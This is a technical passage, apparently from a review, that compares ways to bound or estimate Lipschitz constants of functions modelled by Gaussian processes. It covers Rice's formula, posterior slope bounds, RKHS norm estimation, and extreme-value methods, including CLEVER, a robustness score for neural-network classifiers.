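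The density is exp(−u²/2)/√(2π). Near t = 0 the derivative kernel is 1 − 3t²/2, so f″ has variance 3, and its positive part has mean √3/√(2π). Multiplying the two gives Rice's formula for this process:

upcrossings per unit length = (√3/2π) exp(−u²/2).

The overview *Kac-Rice formula* (2022) traces the formula to Kac's count of the roots of random polynomials and Rice's work on crossings by stationary Gaussian processes. It also states that the formula holds for a stationary GP if and only if the second spectral moment, the variance of the process's derivative, is finite. Here that moment is 3. *Level crossings and other level functionals of stationary Gaussian processes* (Kratz, 2006) surveys results that build on the formula.

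Multiplying by the interval length of 10 and doubling to cover steep descents gives

P(max |f′| > u) ≤ 2(1 − Φ(u)) + (10√3/π) exp(−u²/2),

where Φ is the standard Gaussian distribution function. The right-hand side equals 0.01 at u = 3.56. With probability at least 99 percent, then, L(f) is at most 3.56, and Theorem 3.2 is about 32 times too large.

Since 2(1 − Φ(u)) is at most exp(−u²/2), the inequality also has an explicit solution for any interval length r:

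L(f) ≤ (s/ℓ) √(2 ln((1 + √3 r/(πℓ))/δ)).

For r = 10, this formula gives 3.60. A user with one input and a squared exponential kernel can use it in place of Theorem 3.2 without losing rigour.

The comparison is fair only if 3.56 is close to the prior quantile q, the smallest valid number at this failure probability. Higher moments of the number of crossings give successive corrections, known as the Rice series, and numerical integration can compute the distribution of the maximum directly. Lindgren's *Gaussian integrals and Rice series in crossing distributions* compares the two approaches. A rougher check is enough here. Lindgren's conference paper on Rice's influence describes a theorem that upcrossings of a high level behave like a Poisson process if the underlying process does not clump locally and has little dependence over long distances. Under that approximation, the probability of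 exceeding 3.56 is 0.00995 instead of 0.01, so the bound can hardly be tightened.

### How much each step costs

Rice's formula also bounds the expected maximum, because the mean of a maximum is at most the integral of its tail probability over positive levels. Capping the formula's bound on that probability at 1 and integrating gives at most 1.99 for the expected maximum of f′, whereas Theorem 3.2 gives a bound of 109.2. The entropy integral with the linear distance is 1.96 before it is multiplied by the general-purpose constant 12. In this case, that constant accounts for essentially all of the looseness that remains once the integral is evaluated properly.

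Adding the Borell–TIS term to 1.99 gives a bound of 5.2, compared with 3.56 from counting crossings directly. Using Borell–TIS and treating the two signs separately together make the bound about 1.5 times larger. Borell–TIS is loose here because the maximum over a long interval varies less than a single Gaussian variable. Mario Wschebor credits the inequality to Borell and, independently, to Sudakov and Tsirelson.

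The slack factor of 32 is the product of four losses, none of which adds any protection. The closed form contributes a factor of 3.5, the square-root distance 1.2, the constant 12 about 5.1, and Borell–TIS with the two signs 1.5.

### Replacing the square root with a logarithm

Lederer and colleagues removed most of the largest avoidable loss themselves in the 2021 paper. Its Corollary 8 bounds the maximum of one partial derivative. With one input, and with 2/δ in place of 1/δ to cover both signs, the resulting bound is

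L(f) ≤ v [√(2 ln(2/δ)) + 12 √(2 ln(e(1 + √2)√(4rΛ)/v))].

The domain's size now appears inside a logarithm. In the worked case, the bound is 36.7.

The calculation starts from the same entropy integral as the 2019 proof, but replaces 1 + 4rΛ/ε² with 5.83 · 4rΛ/ε² to make the integral easier to bound. This adds about 4 to the constant, since the Cauchy–Schwarz argument without the replacement gives 32.7. The replacement is valid only when the domain is longer than about 0.04 length scales, a restriction that hardly matters in practice. Wherever the replacement is valid, the 2021 form is smaller than the 2019 form.

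A longer interval makes the advantage much larger:

| Bound on L(f), δ = 0.01 (our own calculations) | Length 10 | Length 1,000 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2019 theorem | 112.5 | 1,095 |
| 2021 corollary, both signs | 36.7 | 45.5 |
| Entropy integral, evaluated numerically | 32.4 | 42.2 |
| Entropy integral with linear distance | 26.7 | 38.1 |
| Rice's formula | 3.6 | 4.7 |

A hundredfold longer interval has a hundred times as many places where the function could be steep, but the Gaussian tail falls so fast that raising the level from 3.6 to 4.7 compensates. The 2019 bound grows with the square root of the length, so its slack factor rises from 32 to 234. The 2021 form's slack factor falls slightly, from 10.3 to 9.7, and approaches 12/√2, or about 8.5, as the interval grows without limit, so this form has the right rate of growth and only its constant is too large.

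The 2023 paper by Lederer and colleagues still uses the older square-root form, which again gives 112.5 and 1,095. Anyone implementing the 2023 theorem can substitute the 2021 bound on the expected maximum, with r set to the greatest distance between two points in the domain, and leave the rest of the proof unchanged.

A bound that is too large is usually just wasteful, but in one use in the 2021 paper it makes a model less safe. To keep the fitting procedure from choosing a prior that is too smooth, Lederer and colleagues let the user state how steep the function may be. If the user says there is at least a 1 percent chance that the slope reaches 20 somewhere, the procedure rejects any kernel parameters for which Corollary 8 gives a bound below 20.

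On an interval ten length scales long, the one-sided bound is 36.5 s/ℓ, so a kernel with s/ℓ = 0.55 passes the test. Under that kernel, a slope of 20 at any given point would be a 36-standard-deviation event. Rice's formula gives a one-sided bound of 3.36 s/ℓ, which would require s/ℓ to be at least 5.9. The paper correctly describes its constraint as a necessary condition, but the constraint allows priors whose typical slopes are about eleven times too small.

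### Several inputs

The proof loses more tightness when the function has more than one input, because it combines the separate bounds on the partial derivatives as if the derivatives all reached their largest values at the same point.

The bound becomes looser as the number of inputs d grows. In a cube with a fixed edge length, the number of nearly independent regions grows exponentially with d, so the largest value of a single partial derivative grows roughly as √d. Taking the norm over d coordinates multiplies this by another √d. The true Lipschitz constant also increases with the number of regions and gradient components, but these two effects add instead of multiplying, so it grows only as √d, apart from a logarithmic factor. The bound is therefore too large by an extra factor of order √d.

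Quantifying this loss requires an equivalent of Rice's formula for several inputs. The usual choice is the expected Euler characteristic, which Adler, Taylor and Worsley's draft book *Applications of Random Fields and Geometry* (2016) covers in detail. The Euler characteristic of a region is the number of its connected pieces, corrected for holes. When u is high, the region where a process exceeds u is usually empty, and when it is not, it is usually a single piece without holes. Its expected Euler characteristic is therefore close to the probability that the maximum exceeds u. On an interval, the expected Euler characteristic is exactly the probability that the process starts above u plus the expected number of upcrossings.

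The process to use is Z(x, u), the slope at point x in direction u. On a square with edges ten length scales long, and with c for the level, the leading term of the expected Euler characteristic is

(100√3/2π)(c² − 1) exp(−c²/2).

The edges of the square add about 11c·exp(−c²/2), and the sum equals 0.01 at c ≈ 4.7. For the same square, Theorem 3.2 gives 223 with r equal to the edge length. The 2021 form gives 73 after the same step of combining coordinates. The slack factor of Theorem 3.2 is now about 48, up from 32 with one input, which is close to the factor of √2 expected from the argument.

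The Euler characteristic can also be used to estimate the expected maximum of Z, for which neither Jing and colleagues nor Sopa and colleagues give a value.

### Kernels whose variance changes across the domain

Under a squared exponential kernel, the slope has the same variance at every point. A non-stationary kernel can make the function steeper in one region than in another, but the proof applies the largest slope variance to the whole domain.

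Suppose the slope has a standard deviation of 3 on one unit of the interval and 1 on the other nine. Applying Rice's formula to each stretch with its own standard deviation, and ignoring the short transitions, gives a bound of 8.9. Using 3 everywhere gives 10.7, which is 3.56 times the largest standard deviation, so the simplification loosens the bound by a factor of 1.2. On an interval like this one, it can loosen a sharp proof's bound by at most a factor of 3.56/2.58, or about 1.4, because any bound has to cover the steepest region, where a single point already requires 2.58 times the largest standard deviation.

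The smoothness constant Λ is also a worst case, and the choice of formula matters more here. The published bounds depend on Λ and the domain size r only through their product, so if the derivative kernel changes a hundred times faster in one small patch, with the variance unchanged, the bounds increase as much as if the interval were a hundred times longer. The 2019 bound rises from 112 to 1,095, and the 2021 bound from 37 to 45.5.

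### Slack that belongs to the guarantee

Under the Poisson approximation, the median Lipschitz constant of draws on the interval of length 10 is about 2.1, although the approximation is rougher at such a low level. For a median draw, even the exact prior quantile q is about 1.7 times too large, and the bound in Theorem 3.2 is about 54 times too large. The factor of 54 is within the range of 10 to 100 that Lederer and colleagues report for their own test function. The proof accounts for a factor of 32, and the requirement to cover 99 percent of functions accounts for the remaining factor of 1.7.

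A better proof cannot reduce the factor of 1.7, and accepting a larger failure probability reduces it only a little. At δ = 0.1, Rice's formula gives a bound of 2.85, about 1.4 times the median. Lowering δ to one in a million raises the bound to about 5.6.

A single Lipschitz constant for the whole domain is also a loose bound when the function is steep only in places. At a typical point of a typical draw, the absolute slope is about 0.67, while the draw's Lipschitz constant L(f) is about 2.1. Even if L(f) is known exactly, it overstates the slope at such a point by a factor of about three.

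Under a stationary prior, dividing the interval into ten pieces and bounding the slope on each does not improve the bound before data arrive. If each piece has a failure probability of 0.001, so that the probability of any failure is at most 0.01, Rice's formula gives a bound of 3.64 for every piece. This is slightly worse than the single bound of 3.56, because the prior is the same on every piece and contains no information about which pieces are steep. Local constants become useful only when the kernel or the data distinguish one region from another.

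### What the sharper methods require

Counting crossings requires more smoothness than chaining does. Under a Matérn 3/2 kernel, f″ has infinite variance. By the theorem in *Kac-Rice formula*, Rice's formula then does not hold and the expected number of crossings is infinite, so the method gives no bound. The entropy integral still gives one. For this kernel, slopes at nearby points differ by an amount proportional to the square root of their distance, so the square-root bound, which is loose for the squared exponential kernel, has the correct form. A Matérn 5/2 kernel is smooth enough for both methods.

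The expected Euler characteristic only approximates the failure probability and may underestimate it. For smooth processes with constant variance, the standard theorem describes how fast the error shrinks as the level rises, but not how large the error is at a particular level. A certificate that requires a strict upper bound can instead use the expected number of local maxima above the level, plus the corresponding counts on the boundary. This expected count is always at least as large as the probability, because a continuous function that exceeds the level somewhere on a compact domain must have a maximum above the level. However, its integral is harder to evaluate than the one for the expected Euler characteristic.

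Michel Talagrand's generic chaining refines the entropy argument by allowing a finer grid where the process varies more, whereas Dudley's integral uses equally fine grids everywhere. It gives upper and lower bounds on the expected maximum that differ only by a universal constant. But Xavier Fernique had already shown that Dudley's integral has the right order for stationary processes, so generic chaining cannot improve the growth rate for a squared exponential kernel. It could help with a strongly non-stationary kernel, but its universal constants are usually large or unstated, and the problem with the 2021 formula is its large constant.

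For one or two inputs, simulation is the most practical way to get a tight number. The user draws many paths from the prior on a fine grid, records the steepest slope of each, and takes a high enough value from the list. With 459 independent paths, the largest recorded slope is at least the 99 percent quantile with 99 percent confidence, because the chance that all 459 slopes fall below the quantile is 0.99⁴⁵⁹, or just under 0.01. With so few paths, though, the result is typically about 4.1, some 14 percent above q. With 10,000 paths, the user can take roughly the 77th largest slope at the same confidence, which lowers the result to about 3.64.

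A grid can also miss the steepest point, which makes the simulated maximum slightly too low. At an interior peak of f′, f″ is zero and the nearest grid point is at most h/2 away, where h is the grid spacing, so the peak exceeds the largest value on the grid by at most h²/8 times the maximum of |f‴|. Bounding |f‴| requires another theorem about the maximum of a GP, but a loose bound is good enough. Applying the 2019 method to f‴, with 0.001 of the failure probability set aside for it, gives a bound of 569. With h = 0.01, the correction is 0.007.

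The computation grows quickly with the number of inputs. For one input on an interval of length 10, a spacing of 0.01 needs 1,001 points, which an ordinary computer can handle easily. With three inputs, a grid of 100 points per input has a million points, and their full covariance matrix would take up about 8 terabytes. Because the squared exponential kernel is a product of one-dimensional kernels, a program can work with one small matrix per input instead. But it still has to evaluate the slopes at every grid point, which for ten inputs would mean 10²⁰ points per path. The 2021 formula, by contrast, takes almost no time to evaluate in any dimension.

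## Bounds that use the observed data

The bound in Theorem 3.2 uses only the prior, so it stays the same however many times the function has been measured. Measurements rule out many of the functions that a prior-based bound has to cover, so a bound that uses the measurements can be smaller. Unless a source is named, the numbers below are calculated from the formulas with a squared exponential kernel, s = ℓ = 1 and σₙ = 0.1.

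### The slope after the measurements

Conditional on the data, f is still a GP, so its partial derivatives are GPs too. The mean of ∂f/∂xⱼ is ∂μ/∂xⱼ, and its variance at x is

vⱼ²(x) = s²/ℓ² − ∂ⱼc(x)ᵀ (K + σₙ²I)⁻¹ ∂ⱼc(x),

where ∂ⱼc(x) contains the derivatives of the kernel values between x and the tested inputs. Sangeerth and colleagues use this formula with a separate length scale for each input. The first term is the prior variance, and the second is the part that the data remove. As with the variance of f itself, only the locations of the measurements matter, so an engineer can calculate in advance how much a planned set of tests will help.

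The function is the sum of the mean μ and a residual f − μ, which has mean zero under the posterior. By the triangle inequality,

L(f) ≤ max ‖∇μ(x)‖ + max ‖∇(f − μ)(x)‖.

The first term comes from the fitted model. The second is the maximum of a GP, so chaining or a count of crossings can bound it, with the posterior variance in place of the prior variance. The resulting bound holds for at least a fraction 1 − δ of functions drawn from the posterior. The bound still depends on the prior because the posterior does.

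A single measurement gives no information about the slope at its own location, where the standard deviation of the slope stays at 1. Two measurements one length scale apart reduce it to 0.19 at their midpoint. Two measurements 0.1 length scales apart reduce it only to 0.82, because dividing the noise by so short a distance leaves an error of 1.4 in the measured slope. In the interior of a long row of measurements one length scale apart, the standard deviation is between about 0.18 and 0.27, and halving the spacing lowers it to about 0.16. At the first and last measurements, which have neighbours on only one side, it is about 0.55 with a spacing of one length scale.

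The standard deviation returns to its prior value within a few length scales of the nearest data. Suppose someone measures the left half of an interval ten length scales long and leaves the right half unmeasured. The prior has hardly changed on the right half, so Rice's formula gives a bound of about 3.4 there, compared with 3.56 for the whole interval without any data. The global constant has therefore barely improved. With measurements one length scale apart across the left half, the slope of the residual there is at most about 1.6 at the same failure probability, and the two ends of the row of measurements account for most of that. The local constant on the left half is at most the steepest slope of μ plus 1.6.

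The global bound therefore improves substantially only when the measurements cover the whole domain. At one measurement per length scale in each dimension, an interval ten length scales long needs about ten measurements, while a ten-dimensional cube with the same edge length needs about 10¹⁰.

### The steepest slope of the posterior mean

In *Batch Bayesian Optimization via Local Penalization* (2016), González, Dai, Hennig and Lawrence keep only the first term of the sum, using the largest gradient norm of the posterior mean as their estimate of L. Their algorithm chooses several test points at once and uses L to estimate how large a region around each chosen point cannot contain the optimum. Lederer and colleagues reject this estimate of L as too low.

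The estimate L(μ) is a poor bound because, whatever the data, it falls below L(f) with posterior probability at least one half. Let x* be the point where the gradient of μ is longest, and let u be the direction of that gradient. Under the posterior, the slope of f at x* in direction u is Gaussian with mean L(μ), so it exceeds L(μ) with probability one half. L(f) is at least as large as this slope, and f may be steeper elsewhere, which raises the probability further.

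In the earlier example with a single measurement y = 1, the estimate is 0.60, while a typical draw from the posterior on an interval of length ten has a Lipschitz constant of about 2. If the measurement had been y = 0, the posterior mean would be flat and the estimate would be zero.

The estimate improves as data accumulate because the residual shrinks. In a batch search, an L that is too small makes the algorithm spread its tests too widely, which can waste evaluations or delay finding the optimum. This may be acceptable when the estimate takes little compute, but a failure probability of at least one half is unacceptable for a safety certificate.

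### A bound on the posterior mean that grows with the data

The 2019 error bound of Lederer and colleagues needs an upper bound on L(μ) as well as on L(f). They get one from the kernel's own Lipschitz constant L_k, which for the squared exponential kernel is 0.61 s²/ℓ. Write α = (K + σₙ²I)⁻¹y, so that μ(x) = c(x)ᵀα. For any two inputs,

|μ(x) − μ(x′)| ≤ ‖c(x) − c(x′)‖ ‖α‖ ≤ L_k √N ‖x − x′‖ ‖α‖.

The first step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The second holds because each of the N kernel values changes by at most L_k‖x − x′‖. Hence

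L(μ) ≤ L_k √N ‖(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹y‖.

For a single measurement, the bound is exact, and with y = 1 it gives 0.60. With more measurements, both steps make the bound looser. The second step treats x as if it lay on the steepest part of every kernel bump, although distant bumps are flat at x and bumps on opposite sides of x slope in opposite directions.

The first step discards the signs of the weights in α. Since (K + σₙ²I)α = y, and Kα contains the model's predictions at the tested inputs,

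α = (y − Kα)/σₙ².

The weights are therefore the model's fitting errors divided by the noise variance. Once the model fits well, these errors look like noise, so positive and negative weights largely cancel in μ but not in ‖α‖, which grows like √N/σₙ. Multiplying ‖α‖ by L_k√N gives a bound of about L_k N/σₙ.

For example, suppose an engineer measures the same input 100 times, and the true value there is 1. All the kernel bumps coincide, so the mean is a single bump of height close to 1, with a steepest slope of about 0.61. The bound is typically about 600, roughly a thousand times larger, and nearly all of the excess comes from the Cauchy–Schwarz step.

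In the appendix to their 2019 paper, Lederer and colleagues prove that their bound grows at most in proportion to N if f is bounded. The calculation with fitting errors shows that it does grow that fast, even after μ has settled. They can tolerate this growth because their error bound multiplies L(μ) by the grid constant τ, which they shrink in proportion to 1/N². Their 2021 and 2023 papers also bound L(μ) using the Lipschitz constant of the kernel.

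A much smaller bound is available at little extra cost. The three-line RKHS argument applies to μ itself, whose norm is finite and easy to compute, and it gives

L(μ) ≤ (s/ℓ) √(αᵀKα).

The matrix K preserves the cancellation between weights. For the 100 repeated measurements, this bound is about 1. For a function drawn from the prior and measured at 1,000 evenly spaced points on an interval ten length scales long, the bound is typically about 4, whereas the standard bound is about 6,000. If the function has only one or two inputs, a user can also evaluate ∇μ on a fine grid and add a small correction for the gaps between grid points.

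### The constant of the prediction error

Adding separate bounds on L(f) and L(μ) gives a valid but loose bound on L(f − μ), so some recent work directly bounds the Lipschitz constant of the error f − μ.

Qing, Moss and Sachs (2026), in *Active Learning for Gaussian Process Regression Under Self-Induced Boltzmann Weights*, study how to choose measurements of an unknown energy function. The model has to be accurate where a Boltzmann distribution, which depends on that same function, puts most of its weight. They use a lemma that they credit to Takeno and colleagues (2025): with probability at least 1 − δ,

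L(f − μ) ≤ b √(ln(4ad/δ)).

The lemma assumes that f is a draw from a GP with a stationary, four times differentiable kernel, on a compact domain inside a cube. The constants a and b depend on the kernel, and Qing and colleagues give no values for them, so the formula, like the tail assumption of Srinivas and colleagues, doesn't give a number. They use the formula to refine a grid as measurements accumulate, which keeps the error between grid points to at most L/t after t measurements. L/T also appears in an exponent in their final guarantee, where T is the total number of measurements, so a large L can make the guarantee much weaker when T is small, although it doesn't change the rate of convergence.

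It is possible to get a numerical bound under the same prior without a or b. If the measurement locations are fixed in advance, f is the sum of two independent Gaussian functions with mean zero, the residual f − μ and the part μ that the data reveal. By a theorem known as Anderson's inequality, adding an independent function of this kind cannot make it more likely that the steepest slope stays below a given level. So for every u,

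P(L(f − μ) ≤ u) ≥ P(L(f) ≤ u).

Every prior-based bound on L(f) is therefore also a bound on L(f − μ), at the same failure probability. For the interval of length ten, this gives a bound of 3.56. With 1,000 measurements, the sum in the 2019 error bound would be about 6,000 for L(μ) plus 112 for L(f). Users who accept the prior can leave L(μ) out of the error bound.

This bound on L(f − μ) does not shrink as data arrive, whereas the one proved by Sangeerth and colleagues does. They treat f as fixed, with RKHS norm at most B, and show that with probability at least 1 − ε over the noise,

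|∂(f − μ)/∂xⱼ (x)| ≤ η vⱼ(x) for all x and j,

η = B + √(ln det(I + K/σₙ²) + 2 ln(1/ε)).

Here vⱼ(x) is the posterior standard deviation of the slope from the start of this section. The proof starts from an earlier theorem on the prediction error, which bounds a data-dependent weighted norm of f − μ with probability at least 1 − ε. The derivative of f − μ at any point is an inner product of f − μ with a derivative of the kernel, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality turns the bound on the norm into a bound on the slope. The bounds on the value and slope of f − μ hold on the same event, so adding the slope bound does not increase the failure probability.

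On an interval ten length scales long with 1,000 evenly spaced measurements, the log-determinant is about 100, and η is about B + 10 for ε = 0.01, whereas covering 99 percent of a Gaussian slope at one point requires a multiplier of only 2.6. But the slope's standard deviation has fallen to about 0.03 away from the ends of the interval, so with B = 5, the error's slope there is at most about 0.5.

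Bounding the slope of the error also helps Sangeerth and colleagues prove that two trajectories of a controlled system converge. Bounding the model error separately on each trajectory would only prove that they come within a constant distance of each other. With a Lipschitz constant L(f − μ) for the error, the errors on the two trajectories differ by at most L(f − μ) times the distance between the trajectories, and this bound shrinks to zero as they converge.

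Their theorem assumes a squared exponential kernel with known parameters, independent Gaussian noise, and a known B for each component of the dynamics. In simulations with 1,500 measurements, they fixed the kernel parameters before collecting the training data and took B from the simulated system. The bounds held in all 200 repetitions. This is consistent with the theorem, but at the failure probability they chose, even an exactly calibrated bound would fail less than once in 200 repetitions on average. The test also doesn't show how an engineer would find B for a real system.

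### Estimating the RKHS norm

Data alone can bound the norm only from below. Without noise, the posterior mean passes through every measurement and has the smallest norm of any function that does, so its norm is at most that of f. In *PACSBO*, Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024) observe that the norm of the mean approaches the true norm from below as measurements accumulate. The data give no upper bound because adding to f a function that is zero at every tested input leaves noise-free measurements unchanged but can make the norm arbitrarily large.

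PACSBO, an algorithm for safe Bayesian optimization, therefore compares f with artificial functions. Safe Bayesian optimization here means tuning a controller without testing any setting whose performance falls below a threshold. The algorithm generates random functions from the RKHS that agree with the measurements up to noise, averages their norms, and adds a margin given by Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sample average can stray from its expected value. The sum exceeds the norm of f with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that the expected norm of the random functions is at least the norm of f. Generating more random functions makes the average more precise but does not test whether this condition holds.

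In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) replace the average with a high quantile. They generate m random functions, discard the few with the largest norms and use the largest remaining norm as B. A neural network can raise this value but never lower it, and the guarantee doesn't depend on the network. In their experiments m is 1,000, so they can discard about 78 functions. With 99 percent confidence over the random functions, B is at least the norm of f with probability at least 90 percent. The error bound has its own failure probability of 1 percent, so the stated probability that every test is safe is 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89 percent.

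The guarantee assumes that, given the data, the norm of f and the norms of the random functions are independent draws from the same distribution. The appendix describes a case where this holds, in which f is a finite sum of kernel bumps. Some bumps are centred on the tested inputs, with weights that fit the measurements. The others have random centres and weights, drawn from the distribution used to generate the random functions.

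Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that for a fixed f this amounts to imposing a prior, so their setting is essentially Bayesian. They argue that assuming a value for B also restricts f in advance, and that their assumption at least lets the data adjust the bound. That is useful in practice, but estimating the norm loses the main advantage of the RKHS assumption over a GP prior, which is a guarantee that also covers atypical functions.

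The experiments test the method mostly under favourable conditions. Among 200 artificial functions with norms between 1 and 10, it underestimated the norm of two, far fewer than the 10 percent allowed. But these test functions were sums of randomly placed kernel bumps, like the random functions the method uses for comparison. The comparison functions also tend to have larger norms, since 500 weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 give a norm of about 13 before the measurements constrain them. The low failure rate is therefore weak evidence about how the method performs on other kinds of functions. The team also tuned the controller of a real inverted pendulum for 30 iterations without an unsafe test, which is encouraging but covers only one system.

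Their algorithm also estimates separate norms on small cubes around the tested points, because a function may be smoother near safe settings than elsewhere. Like local Lipschitz constants, these local norms let the search be less cautious than it would be with a single global norm. However, their corollary guarantees the bound on each cube separately, while a search that relies on many cubes needs all the bounds to hold at once. If each bound has a 10 percent failure probability, the union bound gives no guarantee for ten or more cubes.

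An estimated bound B on the RKHS norm can replace a Lipschitz constant, because f(x) and f(x′) differ by at most B times a distance computed from the kernel. In most of their experiments, Tokmak and colleagues use a Matérn 3/2 kernel with length scale 0.1, for which B = 5 implies a Lipschitz constant of at most 87. They suggest that their approach could also help estimate Lipschitz constants. A user who accepts a GP prior can estimate these constants without the RKHS norm, by simulating functions from the posterior in the same way as from the prior.

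## Estimating the constant from sampled slopes

An engineer who has measurements but no prior and no known RKHS norm can still look at the slopes between measured points. The simplest estimate of L(f) is the steepest of them. If each output yⱼ differs from f(xⱼ) by at most ε, the estimate is

L̂ = max over j ≠ k of (|yⱼ − yₖ| − 2ε) / ‖xⱼ − xₖ‖,

or zero if every term is negative.

L̂ is a lower bound on the true constant L(f) for every function and every choice of inputs. Two outputs differ by at most |f(xⱼ) − f(xₖ)| + 2ε, which is at most L(f)‖xⱼ − xₖ‖ + 2ε. Subtracting 2ε and dividing by the distance between the inputs leaves at most L(f). A safety argument needs an upper bound, however, and how useful L̂ is depends on how far below L(f) it falls. Calculations below are our own unless we name a source.

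### Noise

Without the correction for noise, the estimate can be far too large. Among 1,000 uniformly drawn points on [0, 1], the closest two are about a millionth apart. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 then produces a slope of about 10,000 between them, even if f is constant. Knuth and colleagues assume a deterministic system because two different outputs at the same input would make the slope infinite.

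*Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* extends the formula to noisy inputs by adding twice the input noise to the denominator. Its numerator subtracts only the measurement noise, but it should also subtract the random disturbances that act on the system itself. Otherwise the estimate can exceed L(f), and it is then neither a lower bound nor an upper bound.

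The correction can hide the steepest stretch of f. If f rises by less than 2ε over that stretch, the corrected slope is positive only when the noise exaggerates the rise.

### Steep stretches that the samples miss

As in the earlier example, suppose f is flat except for a spike that covers 0.1 percent of the domain. The chance that 1,000 uniform samples all miss the spike is 0.37, and in that case L̂ is zero, however steep the spike is. Reducing that chance to 1 percent takes 4,603 samples.

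A step is harder to miss than a spike. If f rises by 1 across the same stretch and stays there, the samples on either side show the rise even when none lands on the slope. Those samples are about three times as far apart as the stretch is wide, so L̂ is too low, averaging about 40 percent of the true constant. Noise-free samples can therefore miss a steep section completely only where f rises and falls back between them.

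Such a feature, at a given width, fills a smaller fraction of the domain when the function has more inputs. A cube with edges a tenth as long as the domain's fills 0.1 percent of a three-dimensional domain, but only one part in 10¹⁰ of a ten-dimensional one.

### Fitting an endpoint to the largest slopes

Even when the samples do reach the steep region, the largest slope falls short of L(f). Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, offers a way to estimate the shortfall from how much the largest slope varies between samples. Wood and Zhang proposed this in 1996, and Knuth and colleagues apply it to the error of a learned model as follows:

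1. Draw a batch of N random pairs of inputs and keep the steepest slope.
2. Repeat this for many batches.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the batch maxima by maximum likelihood. Its distribution function is exp(−((γ − w)/α)^β) for w below γ and 1 above, so γ is the largest possible value.
4. Compare the fitted and observed distributions with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, and give up if the test rejects the fit at the 5 percent level.
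5. Take the fitted γ as the constant, and add an allowance of Φ⁻¹(ρ) standard errors, where ρ is the desired confidence. For ρ = 0.99, that is 2.33 standard errors.

The reverse Weibull form follows from how rare near-maximal slopes are. Suppose a random pair has a slope above L(f) − u with probability close to c·u^β when u is small. The chance that none of N pairs has such a slope is (1 − c·u^β)^N, or about exp(−N·c·u^β). The largest of the N slopes therefore approximately follows a reverse Weibull distribution with endpoint γ = L(f) and scale α = (N·c)^(−1/β).

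For f(x) = x − x³/3 on [−1, 1], the slope between a and b is 1 − (a² + ab + b²)/3, so L(f) = 1. The pairs with slopes above 1 − u form an ellipse, and for small u a random pair falls in it with probability 2.72u. Hence β = 1, and the largest slope in a batch of 100 pairs falls short of L(f) by 0.004 on average. The method works well here because extrapolation only has to correct this small gap.

Estimating the constant this way becomes much harder as the number of inputs grows. For a smooth function of d inputs whose steepest point lies inside the domain, a pair has a slope close to the maximum only if both points lie near the steepest point and the line between them runs nearly along the gradient. Counting the dimensions of that set gives β = (3d − 1)/2, or 14.5 for ten inputs. Halving the gap between the largest sampled slope and the true constant then takes about 23,000 (2^14.5) times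 as many pairs per batch. A reverse Weibull distribution with such a large β is also hard to distinguish from a Gumbel distribution, which has no endpoint, so the batch maxima contain little information about the endpoint γ.

By the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, if the suitably rescaled maxima of independent draws converge to a non-trivial distribution, the limit is Gumbel, Fréchet or reverse Weibull. Kazemi, Majumdar and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Driven Abstraction-Based Control Synthesis*, argue that the limit must be reverse Weibull because the slopes of a Lipschitz function are bounded and only that family has an upper endpoint. This doesn't follow, because rescaled maxima can have a Gumbel limit even if the original variable is bounded. For example, if f′(x) = 1 − 1/ln(1/|x|) near zero, the derivative exceeds 1 − u only where |x| is below exp(−1/u). The probability of sampling such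 a point shrinks faster than any power of u as u approaches zero, and the rescaled maxima of the sampled derivatives have a Gumbel limit.

### What the fit test and the allowance cover

The confidence ρ is exact only for infinitely large batches, and passing the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does not show that finite batches are large enough. With 50 batches, the test at the 5 percent level rejects the fit only when the empirical and fitted distribution functions differ somewhere by at least about 0.19. This standard threshold is too lenient when α, β and γ were estimated from the same data. A good fit to the bulk of the batch maxima is also little evidence that the estimated endpoint is accurate.

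Passing the test does not rule out a hidden spike either. If a spike added to x − x³/3 fills one part in 100,000 of the domain, the 10,000 inputs in fifty batches of 100 pairs all miss it with probability about 0.90. In that case the batch maxima are the same as they would be without the spike, so the test is just as likely to pass and the fitted γ is close to 1, however steep the spike is.

The allowance in the last step is meant to cover the random error in fitting γ when the reverse Weibull model is correct, but it can fail even then. Richard Smith showed in 1985 that the usual standard errors for such an endpoint require β to be greater than 2, and β is 1 in the one-input example.

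Kazemi and colleagues use this type of estimate, without the test or the allowance, to design controllers from sampled trajectories. They compare only points within a chosen distance of each other, which helps because distant pairs rarely have near-maximal slopes. Their guarantee is meant to hold on the whole state space with high confidence, and they contrast it with weaker guarantees that allow errors on a small part of the space. But the guarantee includes a correction proportional to the estimated constant, so if the samples miss a steep region, the correction may be too small and the guarantee can fail there.

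*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) still recommends this method for an exploration algorithm that needs a Lipschitz constant, with pairs drawn from an existing dataset. Reusing a dataset makes the problem worse, because no batch can contain a slope steeper than the steepest one in the data. As the batches grow, every maximum approaches that slope. Drawing more batches gives a more precise estimate of a property of the dataset, but adds no information about f.

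### CLEVER

In 2018, Weng, Zhang and colleagues used the same idea in CLEVER, a robustness score for neural-network classifiers that estimates how far an input x₀ must move before the predicted class changes. Let g(x) be the score of the class predicted at x₀ minus the score of a rival class. If g has Lipschitz constant L near x₀, no change shorter than g(x₀)/L can make g negative. CLEVER samples gradients of g in a ball around x₀, keeps the largest norm in each batch, and fits a reverse Weibull distribution to these maxima to estimate L. Because L is in the denominator, an estimate that is too low makes the classifier look more robust than it is.

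Neural networks are poorly suited to this extrapolation. For a smooth network with d inputs, the same counting argument applied to gradient norms gives β = d/2. A 32 by 32 pixel colour image has 3,072 inputs, so β would be 1,536. Many networks are piecewise linear instead, so their gradients take only finitely many values and the batch maxima have no reverse Weibull limit.

Ian Goodfellow objected in the same year that an estimate of a lower bound is not itself a lower bound. His counterexample relied on gradient masking, in which a network's gradients are nearly useless even though small changes to the input still change its answer. If a network first rounds its inputs to fixed levels, its gradient is zero almost everywhere. CLEVER then samples only zero gradients and returns its maximum score, even though a small change may push an input across a rounding threshold and change its predicted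 class.

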